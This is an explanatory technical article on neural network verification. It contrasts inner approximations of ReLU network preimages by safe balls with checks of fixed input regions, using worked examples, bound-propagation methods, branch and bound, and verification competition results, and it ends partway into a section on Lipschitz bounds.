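# Inner-approximating neural network preimages with balls, compared with verifying fixed input regions

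## Preimages and how to approximate them

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns another list of numbers as output. Engineers train these functions to steer vehicles, predict flows in power grids and classify images, and in some of these uses a wrong output does real damage. Neural network verification means trying to prove that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement. Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

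Most verification work starts from a set of inputs and bounds the possible outputs. The reverse problem is to start from the acceptable outputs and find the set of all inputs that lead to them, called the preimage. Nobody can write down the preimage exactly for large networks, so researchers approximate it with simpler shapes. One of the simplest is a ball.

### ReLU networks and output requirements

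A network computes in layers. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, a paper on filling preimages with balls, write layer i as

zⁱ = Wⁱẑⁱ⁻¹ + βⁱ,  ẑⁱ = max(zⁱ, 0),

where ẑ⁰ is the input x, Wⁱ is a matrix of weights and βⁱ a list of constants. The function max(z, 0) is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer skips this step, so the network's output f(x) is simply the last z. Training sets the weights, and from then on f is an ordinary function that anyone can study like any other.

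Where the sign of every ReLU's argument is fixed, f is a linear function plus a constant. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, prove that every ReLU network is continuous and that its input space divides into polyhedra, on each of which the network computes a function of this form. A polyhedron is a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron.

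The following network is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output. It is linear on each of the four quadrants of the plane. Both inputs range from −2 to 2, so the input domain is the square [−2, 2]², with area 16.

The output requirement is the condition that the output must meet, here f(x) ≥ 0. An input is safe if its output meets this condition; otherwise it is a violation. Real requirements look more complicated but usually reduce to the same form. In the power-grid example of Chehade and colleagues, each predicted value must stay below a limit. In their image example, the score of the correct class must exceed the score of a rival class. Both are linear inequalities on the output. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes the standard way to reduce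 them to this form, which is to add a linear layer that computes the left-hand side of each inequality and require every new output to be at least zero.

### Image and preimage

The image of a set X of inputs is the set of outputs it produces, f(X) = {f(x) : x in X}. For the small network the image of the whole square is the interval from −1 to 3. The preimage goes the other way. Given a set O of acceptable outputs, it is

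f⁻¹(O) = {x in the domain : f(x) in O}.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this set the restricted preimage because its definition includes the domain. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) calls the same set the AllDNN-Verification problem.

The notation f⁻¹ refers here to a preimage, which is a set that can contain many inputs or none. An inverse function, which is often written the same way, would have to return exactly one input for each output, and a ReLU network generally does not have one. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) attributes this to ReLU being constant on the negative numbers. For example, ReLU maps both −0.3 and −1.7 to zero, so later layers receive the same value for both.

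Mapping an input forward through the small network and then back can lose a lot of information. The input (−1, −1) has output −1, but the preimage of −1 is the entire lower-left quadrant of the square domain, which has area 4 and is a quarter of the square. The preimage of 3 is only the corner (2, 2), the preimage of 1 is a bent line with no area, and the preimage of 5 is empty because no input in the domain produces that output. In general, X always lies inside f⁻¹(f(X)) and is usually smaller, as Forets and Schilling (2023) recall in *The inverse problem for neural networks*.

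### The preimage of the small network

Forets and Schilling compute exact preimages by working backwards through the layers. If a linear layer computes y = Wx + b and its output must satisfy Cy ≤ d, then substituting for y gives the condition on its input, CWx ≤ d − Cb. A ReLU layer requires a separate case for each combination of input signs, since each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero.

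For the small network, the requirement f(x) ≥ 0 first becomes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≥ 1. Two units then give four cases.

| Quadrant of the domain | f(x) there | Safe part | Safe area |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≥ 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 1 | x₂ ≥ 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 | none | 0 |

The preimage is therefore an L-shaped region of area 7.5, or 47% of the domain. One arm runs down the right edge of the square and the other runs left along the top. They meet in the upper-right quadrant, in a square with a small triangle missing. The remaining 8.5 units of area are violations.

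Four cases are easy to handle, but according to Forets and Schilling, a network with k layers of n ReLUs each can have on the order of 2ᵏⁿ pieces, so this exact method stops working for networks of any practical size.

### Why preimages have awkward shapes

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The L-shape is not convex, because the inputs (2, −2) and (−2, 2) both give f = 1 but their midpoint (0, 0) gives f = −1. So the average of two safe inputs is not always safe, even in a network with two hidden units.

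A preimage can also consist of separate pieces. The one-input network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 equals |x| − 1, so its output is nonnegative when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. This also happens in trained networks. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to imitate the parabola x²/20, using 100 samples from −20 to 20, and then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. They got two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48], whereas the true parabola reaches those values at about ±45. The network had kept the two-sided shape far from its training data, but the positions were badly wrong. This would have been hard to discover with forward checks, since nobody would have known which inputs to check.

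A network's width affects whether a region can split into separate pieces. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) prove that the region where a classifier gives one class the highest score is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input, and the weight matrices have full rank. Their proof needs a strictly increasing activation such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, so it does not carry over directly to plain ReLU. Restricting the domain can also split a preimage. If we keep only the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ ½, the small network's preimage loses its whole corner piece, leaving two arms that no longer touch.

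Without a domain restriction, the L-shape's right arm extends down forever and its top arm extends left forever. This reflects a general theorem, which Grigsby and Lindsey reprove. If a network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input, the set where f lies above a threshold is either empty or unbounded, and the same is true of the set where f lies below it. With a single hidden layer one unit wider than the input, such a set can have one bounded piece but no more, for nondegenerate thresholds.

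So any statement about the size of a preimage needs a domain, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the answer depends on the box. On [−2, 2]², the small network is safe for 47% of inputs. On [−10, 10]², the same network is safe for 70%, an area of 279.5 out of 400.

### Inner and outer approximations

An inner approximation is a set that lies entirely within the preimage, so every input in it meets the requirement and can be certified as safe. Inputs outside it may or may not be safe. An outer approximation is a set that contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it violates the requirement. Inputs inside it may or may not meet the requirement. Inner and outer approximations are also called under-approximations and over-approximations.

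For the small network, the rectangle where x₁ runs from 1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 2 is an inner approximation, because f(x) = x₁ − 1 + ReLU(x₂) there and neither x₁ − 1 nor ReLU(x₂) can be negative. Its area is 4, so its coverage, the share of the preimage it contains, is 53%. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the preimage, is an outer approximation. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) aim for this set in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. Here it is the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1, with area 11.5. Together, the two sets settle a little over half of the domain, with 4 units of area provably safe and 4.5 provably violations. Of the 7.5 units left undecided, the exact calculation shows that 3.5 are safe and 4 are not. No convex outer approximation is tighter, so ruling out more inputs requires a nonconvex one.

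An outer approximation can still prove safety when O holds the bad outputs rather than the good ones. Kotha and colleagues consider a controlled object in a room with an obstacle and take O to be the obstacle. The preimage is then the set of states from which the object hits the obstacle one step later. An outer approximation contains all of those states, so an object that starts outside it won't hit the obstacle in that step.

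The same reversal works well on the small network. All its violations lie in the box [−2, 1]², which has area 9. Everything in the domain outside that box is therefore safe, and this amounts to 7 of the 7.5 units of safe area, far more than the rectangle above. (The example is a kind one, because the violations happen to fill most of a box.)

In some problems, the preimage of the bad outputs should be empty. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark which states of a controlled system are safe. They define a violation set, which contains the states where the marking breaks the rules of a valid certificate, so the certificate is valid exactly when this set is empty. During training they only need to cover the set, because they recheck each sampled state before using it. They leave the final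 proof to a separate verifier.

A method is sound if it never declares safe a region that contains a violation. The rectangle and the reversed box both meet this standard because a short argument covers every point in them. Some published preimage methods don't aim for soundness. Marzari and colleagues define both the strict problem and a looser one that tolerates a small share of wrong inputs, with a stated level of confidence that the share stays small. A set that satisfies only the looser version can be useful, but it is not an inner approximation.

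### Norms and balls

A ball is the set of all inputs within a radius r of a centre c. Its shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Three norms are common in this field.

| Norm | Length of a vector v | In two dimensions | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest \|vᵢ\| | square, area 4r² | cube, volume 8r³ |
| ℓ₂ | √(v₁² + v₂² + …) | disc, area about 3.14r² | sphere, volume about 4.19r³ |
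| ℓ₁ | \|v₁\| + \|v₂\| + … | diamond, area 2r² | octahedron, volume about 1.33r³ |

The ℓ∞ ball lets every input change by up to r independently of the others. The ℓ₁ ball limits the total absolute change across all inputs to r, so a large change in one leaves less for the rest. The ℓ₂ ball limits the straight-line distance from the center to r. At the same radius, the ℓ₁ ball fits inside the ℓ₂ ball, which fits inside the ℓ∞ ball. But the largest radius that stays free of violations also changes with the norm, so this ordering does not settle which norm is best for filling a preimage.

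All three treat a one-unit change in any input as equally large. Inputs with different units, such as a temperature in degrees and a pressure in pascals, therefore need rescaling before a ball is meaningful.

A safe ball is a ball with a proof that every input in it meets the requirement. For example, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around (1, 1) is the square [0.5, 1.5]². The small network's output never falls when either input rises, so its lowest value on this square is f = 0, at the corner (0.5, 0.5), and the whole square is safe. Any larger ball around (1, 1) would include points with x₁ + x₂ < 1, which violate the requirement. A collection of safe balls is also an inner approximation, whether or not the balls overlap, and Chehade and colleagues use such collections for regions that are not convex or come in several pieces.

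### Two questions about the same set

Fixed-region verification starts with a region S chosen beforehand, often a ball of a given radius around a known input. The verifier has to decide whether S is safe, meaning that every input in it meets the requirement. This is true exactly when the image f(S) lies inside O or, equivalently, when S lies inside the preimage f⁻¹(O). A verifier can prove S safe by enclosing f(S) in a larger set that still fits inside O, or by finding a smaller set within f⁻¹(O) that still contains S.

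For the small network, every point in the square [0.5, 1.5]² is safe. The square [0, 1]² fails the check because (0, 0) gives −1, even though exactly half of the square is safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider a graded version, in which at least a proportion p of a region must be safe. An inner approximation can prove such a claim because its volume is a lower bound on the preimage's volume.

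Asking which inputs are safe requires no region beyond the domain itself. The answer is a set of inputs, and for the small network the complete set is the L-shape. For a larger network the answer will be an inner approximation, and we do not know in advance where it will lie or how much of the preimage it will miss.

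## The case for fixing the input region and checking the outputs

Fixed-region verification avoids that uncertainty because an engineer chooses the region before the analysis begins. The choice often follows from the requirement. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has ten safety properties, several of which cover only part of the space of flight situations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification programs, describes a group of networks that estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. Some of their properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs lie in certain ranges. For the neural safety certificates mentioned earlier, the region is the entire bounded state space.

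In cases like these, a proof establishes exactly the property someone wanted to check. An inner approximation of the preimage might cover 95% of the same region and still leave out the situations the property is about.

### Minimising the output over the region

Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial for control engineers, puts the common verification questions into one form. Let S be the region and f(x) ≥ 0 the output requirement. The task is then to find

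m = min { f(x) : x in S }.

The region is safe exactly when m ≥ 0. A requirement with several inequalities needs one minimisation per inequality. For a classifier, this means one per rival class, where f is the correct class's score minus the rival's.

For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 1) is the square [0.6, 1.4]². As with the ball of radius ½, f is smallest at the lower-left corner. That corner is (0.6, 0.6), where f = 0.2, so the square is safe. At radius 0.6 the corner moves to (0.4, 0.4), where f = −0.2, and the check fails. Running the network on (0.4, 0.4) confirms the violation.

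We can't read off the minimum of a trained network like this. The function isn't convex, so a downhill search may stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. Many verifiers still run such a search first, because it takes little compute and a single violation shows that the property fails. But failing to find a violation doesn't prove that the property holds.

A proof of safety needs a lower bound, a number L guaranteed to be no larger than m. If L ≥ 0, the region is safe. If L < 0, the region may contain a violation, or the bound may be too loose, in which case the result is a false alarm. Everett therefore lists three possible answers to a verification question, yes, no and unsure.

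### Interval bounds

The fastest way to get a lower bound is to carry a range of values through the network. Suppose each input xᵢ of a unit lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then w·x + b is smallest when xᵢ equals lᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative, and largest when these choices are reversed. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Repeating these two steps layer by layer gives a range for the output.

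On the square [0.6, 1.4]², each ReLU of the small network outputs values in [0.6, 1.4], so the network's output lies between 0.2 and 1.8. Both bounds are exact because the two units depend on different inputs and can reach their extremes together.

Units that share an input usually can't. Take a network with one input,

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½),

on the region [−1, 1], with the requirement g(x) ≥ 0. The output is zero up to x = 0, climbs to ½ at x = ½ and stays there, so the requirement holds everywhere. Interval bounds give [0, 1] for the first ReLU and [0, ½] for the second, and therefore a lower bound of 0 − ½ = −½ for the output. To reach that value, the first ReLU would need an input of zero or less while the second needed an input of 1. The alarm is false.

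Errors of this kind are always on the cautious side. The computed range contains every output that the region can produce, plus some that it can't, so the method is sound. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, apply the same reasoning to networks with several outputs. They bound the outputs from above in a number of chosen directions. Each bound cuts off part of the output space, what remains is a polytope around all the reachable outputs, and the network is safe if that polytope fits inside the acceptable set. Loose bounds make the polytope too large, and then a safe network fails the test. (In a control loop, where outputs influence the next inputs, Everett notes that the excess compounds from step to step.)

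### Linear bounds

Intervals lose track of how a unit depends on the input. The CROWN family of methods keeps part of that dependence by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. When the argument z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. A ReLU in this position is unstable, since its argument can have either sign. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU simply equals z, and if u ≤ 0 it equals zero, so these stable ReLUs need no approximation.

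Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, lay out the procedure of one member of the family, α-CROWN, in three steps. It first computes l and u for every ReLU in a layer. It then replaces each ReLU with a line, using the lower line where the ReLU adds to the quantity being minimised and the upper line where it subtracts. Finally, it substitutes backwards through the layers until the bound is a linear function of the input, c·x + d. The minimum of such a function over a ball with centre p and radius r has a closed form:

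c·p + d − r‖c‖\*,

where ‖c‖\* is the sum of the |cᵢ| for an ℓ∞ ball, the straight-line length of c for an ℓ₂ ball, and the largest |cᵢ| for an ℓ₁ ball. For the ℓ∞ ball the reason is easy to see: the worst input moves every coordinate by r against the sign of its coefficient.

In both squares around (1, 1), the small network's ReLUs are stable and the linear function is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its value at the centre is 1, and ‖c‖\* is 2. The formula therefore gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at radius 0.4 and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at radius 0.6, as before. For an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.4, the formula gives about 0.43.

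For g, both ReLUs are unstable. The second one's argument runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is (x + 1)/4, and

g(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/4.

Choosing α = 0 gives a lower bound of −½ over the region, which is no better than intervals, and α = 1 gives −1. The best choice, α = ¼, cancels the x terms and gives −¼, which still leaves a false alarm. α-CROWN searches for good slopes, with one α for each unstable ReLU.

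Semidefinite programs, a kind of convex optimisation problem over matrices, give tighter relaxations that can represent how the values of many units vary together. According to Chiu and colleagues, however, they still require too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

### Splitting until every part is decided

If the lower bound is negative but the verifier has found no violation, it can use branch and bound, which divides the problem and tries again on each part. A part is finished when its lower bound is nonnegative, and a violation in any part ends the whole check. The verifier splits any other part further.

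A verifier can divide the region by fixing the state of an unstable ReLU. Suppose it splits g on its second ReLU. Where that ReLU is inactive, x ≤ ½ and g(x) = ReLU(x), which is never negative. Where it is active, x ≥ ½ and g(x) = x − (x − ½) = ½. Both parts are safe, so one split shows that the whole region is safe and removes the false alarm.

In principle this always reaches an answer for a ReLU network. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, f is linear on that part and a linear program can find its exact minimum. But each split can double the number of parts, so k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ parts, and the order of splitting matters a great deal. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues try out candidate splits before committing to one. In Marabou, one of the two verifiers they modified, they simulate two levels of splits and count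 how many other ReLUs become stable on each side. If the counts are a and b, the split scores ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises 9 ReLUs on one side and 1 on the other scores 0.8, while one that stabilises 5 on each side scores 2.3. The simulation takes a lot of computation, so they use it near the start of the search, where a poor choice causes the most repeated work. Lookahead let the verifiers solve up to 57% more problems.

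The other way to divide the problem is to split the input region. Everett points out that relaxations get looser as the input set grows, so smaller pieces help. For g, cutting [−1, 1] in half and then halving the right half gives [−1, 0], [0, ½] and [½, 1]. Interval bounds, the crudest method, now give a minimum of 0 on each piece, so they succeed after two cuts. Splitting works well with few inputs, but with many there are too many directions to cut.

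### The exact mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program hands the choice of ReLU states to a general-purpose solver. For one unstable ReLU with argument z between l and u, output y and a yes-or-no variable a, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, this gives y = z and z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The other upper limit on y has no effect in either case, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. They are called "big-M" constraints because the textbook version uses one large constant M in place of both u and −l.

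The small network needs two yes-or-no variables over its whole domain [−2, 2]², one for each ReLU, with l = −2 and u = 2 for both. Their four combinations are the four quadrants in the earlier table. On the square [0.4, 1.6]², both ReLUs are stable, so no yes-or-no variables are needed and an ordinary linear program finds the minimum of −0.2.

A solver typically begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The limits on y then give the same upper line as linear bound propagation, u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, y can be at most 1 when z = 0, but with an unnecessarily large M of 100, it can be as high as 50. Tight values of l and u therefore save the solver a lot of work, and bound propagation can compute them quickly. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, combines bound propagation with a solver in this way on smaller networks.

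The exact encoding raises no false alarms (leaving aside rounding), but it can be slow to solve. Everett notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that solving it is often prohibitively slow for networks of reasonable size.

### What current verifiers can solve

In the 2026 competition, organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a violation, and lost 150 for each wrong one. Whoever proposed a benchmark chose the time limit for each check. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 checks on 467 networks.

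Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of these, or 94%, proving 1,982 regions safe and finding violations in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, which suggests that the techniques are now well documented. A deliberately minimal entry, which searched downhill for violations and computed linear bounds but did no splitting, decided 46%. Much of the gap between it and α,β-CROWN comes from splitting.

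The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per check | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
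| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu checks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds each for many of these checks.

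Network size is a poor guide to verification difficulty. α,β-CROWN decided every check on the 138-million-parameter network but only 62% of those on transformers about two thousand times smaller. The large network's benchmark includes some very small regions, in which only one pixel changes, and small regions leave most ReLUs stable. Transformers also contain operations other than ReLU that are harder to bound. Another tool claimed to have proved all 200 transformer regions safe, but the benchmark offers little chance to catch a mistaken proof because its designers had removed most cases with known violations. In the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 decided checks were violations, and no tool proved any region safe.

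These percentages don't measure how often verification would succeed in ordinary use. The entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed several of them. But designers often remove easy cases on purpose. For the transformers, they dropped images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify. The organisers also recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools, though only one from the winner.

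The designer of another benchmark tested α,β-CROWN less selectively, running it on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. All six classifiers had been trained with methods meant to make them provably robust. One of them classified 84% of the images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66%, meaning that for 66% of the images the verifier could also prove that no small change would alter the correct answer.

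The year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 checks on 16 benchmarks. The two totals aren't comparable because the benchmarks changed. In both reports, the approach that works best is linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound.

### Regions measured in the ℓ₂ norm

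Most input regions in the competition are boxes, including ℓ∞ balls. Round regions, such as spherical safe balls, are harder for the same tools to certify.

The last step of linear bound propagation handles an ℓ₂ ball exactly, as the closed form above shows, but earlier steps lose precision. The lines that replace the ReLUs must hold for every combination of arguments within their separate ranges, which together form a box. Chiu and colleagues point out that if the true set of arguments is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box lie √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For 3,072 dimensions, the number of inputs in a small colour image, the factor is about 55. The bounds must allow for this extra space even though no input leads there.

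An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, tightened the bounds by adding an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. But a layer's weights usually rotate the ellipsoid, so SDP-CROWN had to enclose the result in a new, larger one at each layer. This worked well for networks trained to limit how quickly their outputs can change, and poorly for others. The new method of Chiu and colleagues keeps the rotated shape, so the first layer adds no error and later layers carry forward only the errors from earlier ones. On five small networks for digits and small photographs, none of them trained to limit output changes, it raised the share of images verified by between 17% and 57.5% over the best previous methods, and by between 27% and 63.5% with branch and bound. These large gains show how loose the earlier ℓ₂ bounds were.

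### When the check fails

The main objection to fixing the region is that a failed check gives little information. If a verifier finds one violation, we know the region is unsafe but almost nothing about the rest of it. For example, in the square [0.4, 1.6]², the small network's violations fill only the triangle below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which has an area of 0.02 out of a total of 1.44. Over 98% of the square is safe, but the verdict is the same as it would be if the whole square were unsafe.

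In the safeNLP benchmark, each region is a box around the numerical representations of a sentence and its paraphrases, and 662 of the 1,080 boxes contain a violation. Some of those violations may be at points that don't correspond to any of the paraphrases, because a box also includes the space between and around the points that do. The verdict alone doesn't distinguish a box that is almost entirely safe from one that is almost entirely unsafe.

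One reply is that it is sometimes enough to know that a property fails. If the property must hold in every listed situation, a single violation means the network needs more work, and the violating input is a good place to start.

When the safe part of a region is still useful, splitting the region can locate it. For example, if the square [0.4, 1.6]² is cut into four equal squares, interval bounds prove three of them safe, leaving [0.4, 1]². Cutting that into four again leaves only [0.4, 0.7]² undecided, so two rounds certify 94% of the original region. A third round brings this to 95%, and further rounds approach the true safe share of 98.6%. Some existing tools can do something similar. Ladner and colleagues describe NNV, which can construct the complete set of violating inputs in its exact mode, and CORA, which repeatedly tightens an enclosure around the unsafe inputs. Any input in the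 region but outside that enclosure is safe.

A verifier used in this way computes an inner approximation of the preimage within the region. The two approaches then differ only in where they search and which shapes they use. This argument is weaker for networks with many input dimensions. Halving every side of a safeNLP box, which has 30 dimensions, would produce about a billion pieces. Verifiers avoid this on images by splitting on ReLUs instead, but the resulting pieces are hard to use as a description of safe inputs. The set of inputs that activate a ReLU deep in the network is itself a preimage, so describing it raises the original problem again.

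## The case for balls: the largest safe ball around one input

A ball avoids this problem because its description stays short no matter how complicated the network is. A centre c, a radius r and a norm define it. For a small colour image with 3,072 input values, that is 3,073 numbers and the name of a norm. To check whether a new input x lies in the ball, we compare ‖x − c‖ with r, without running the network.

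Users of the network can also read the radius as a tolerance for input error. Suppose c is the input an engineer expects and the safe ball around it has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. Then every coordinate of the actual input can differ from c by up to 0.5 at once, and the output still meets the requirement. In a summary for general readers, Chehade and colleagues compare such balls to "protective bubbles" around certain points.

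The drawback of a ball is that it grows equally in all directions, so it must stop at the first violation in any of them. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, both inputs could rise from (1, 1) to the edge of the domain without violating the property. The ℓ∞ ball around (1, 1) still stops at radius 0.5, because inputs just beyond its lower-left corner violate it.

### The nearest violation

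If the centre c is safe, the largest safe ball around it reaches exactly as far as the closest violation. Its radius is

ρ = min { ‖x − c‖ : f(x) < 0 }.

The radius of the largest safe ball around an input c is the distance from c to the nearest violation, so any larger ball contains at least one. Fixed-region verification minimises the output while limiting the distance from c. To find the radius, we swap the objective and the constraint, so the big-M encoding of a ReLU network works for both problems. If the requirement has several inequalities, each one has its own nearest violation, and the closest of them sets the radius.

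(Strictly speaking, there may be no closest violation, because the violations can come arbitrarily close to the line f(x) = 0 without including it. Chehade and colleagues let their solver look for points with f(x) ≤ 0 instead, which errs on the side of caution. The earlier network g meets its requirement everywhere, but it outputs exactly zero for all x ≤ 0, so this version would stop a ball around x = 1 at radius 1.)

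We can work out ρ by hand for the small network at (1, 1). Both inputs are positive near this point, so f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the violations begin at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, derive the distance from c to a flat boundary a·x = b:

|a·c − b| / ‖a‖\*.

This formula is the closed form for linear bounds solved for the radius, with the same ‖a‖\*. For the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, a = (1, 1) and the numerator is 1.

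| Norm | ‖a‖\* | Radius at (1, 1) | Where the ball touches the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ₂ | √2 | 0.707 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 | everywhere from (0, 1) to (1, 0) |

The other three quadrants have different formulas for f, but reaching them from (1, 1) requires changing at least one input by 1, so they contain no closer violation. The ℓ₁ diamond is the smallest of the three shapes at equal radius, but here it has the largest area (2, against 1.57 for the disc and 1 for the square) because its radius can be twice the square's.

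### Finding the same radius with forward checks

Researchers who fix the input region also often choose a ball. The experiments in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) use 690 problems. Each problem is to check whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the image changes by no more than a given amount, which is the ball's radius. A search chose each radius, lowering it whenever the verifier found a violation inside the ball.

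A search like this can compute ρ itself. Start with a radius known to be safe and a larger one known to contain a violation, and check the ball halfway between. A proof of safety raises the lower end of the interval and a violation lowers the upper end. Each check halves the interval, so ten checks narrow a length of 1 to 1/1024, or just under 0.001. For the small network at (1, 1) in the ℓ₂ norm, starting from 0 and 1, the first five checks give:

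- 0.5, safe
- 0.75, violation
- 0.625, safe
- 0.6875, safe
- 0.71875, violation

The radius therefore lies between 0.6875 and 0.71875, and the true value is 0.707.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) improve this procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. When the verifier returns a violating input, they lower the upper end to that input's distance from the centre, which may be well below the radius they tested. They also reuse some results from earlier checks. If the verifier has proved that no violation in a large ball has, say, ReLU 3 active and ReLU 8 inactive, the same holds in every smaller ball around the same centre, so later checks can skip that combination.

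They tested the procedure on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, with a precision of 0.001. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Without reuse, their verifier finished 160 images within the time limit. With reuse, it finished 185, and the average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds. The faster version still failed to determine the radius to the required precision within the time limit for more than 80% of the images.

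Even ten checks can take a long time, because the checks closest to ρ are the slowest. Just below ρ, the lowest output in the ball is barely above zero, so only a very accurate lower bound can prove that it is positive. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a search first tried 20 radii up to 0.4 and then moved in steps of 0.002 towards the point where the answer changes, with a time limit of one hour per check. Many of the checks near that point timed out.

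A verifier that relies on loose bounds may fail to prove that a safe ball is safe. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also uses bisection, which it describes as a natural and common method, but with such a verifier. Its search therefore returns the largest radius that the verifier can prove safe, which may be far below ρ.

Bisection also narrows a real-valued radius only to a short interval, though it can find the exact radius when the network's inputs come in fixed steps. *QVIP* (2022), a method for networks that calculate with integers, can find the exact largest radius either by bisection or by using a solver to maximise the radius directly. With 256 possible pixel values, eight bisection checks are enough.

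When the centre and norm are fixed, fixed-region verification with bisection and the nearest-violation problem therefore give the same radius. Bisection works because the radius is the only unknown and the answer changes once, from safe to unsafe, as the radius grows. This is no longer true when the centre can move or the region can have a different width for each input, and the two approaches differ only in these cases. A two-input ball with a free centre, for example, has three unknowns, and moving the centre can make the ball safe or unsafe.

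### Radii from Lipschitz bounds

The cheapest way to get a safe radius is to limit how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant of f is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. If f(c) is positive, the output can't fall below zero until x has moved at least f(c)/L away from c. The ball of that radius is therefore safe.

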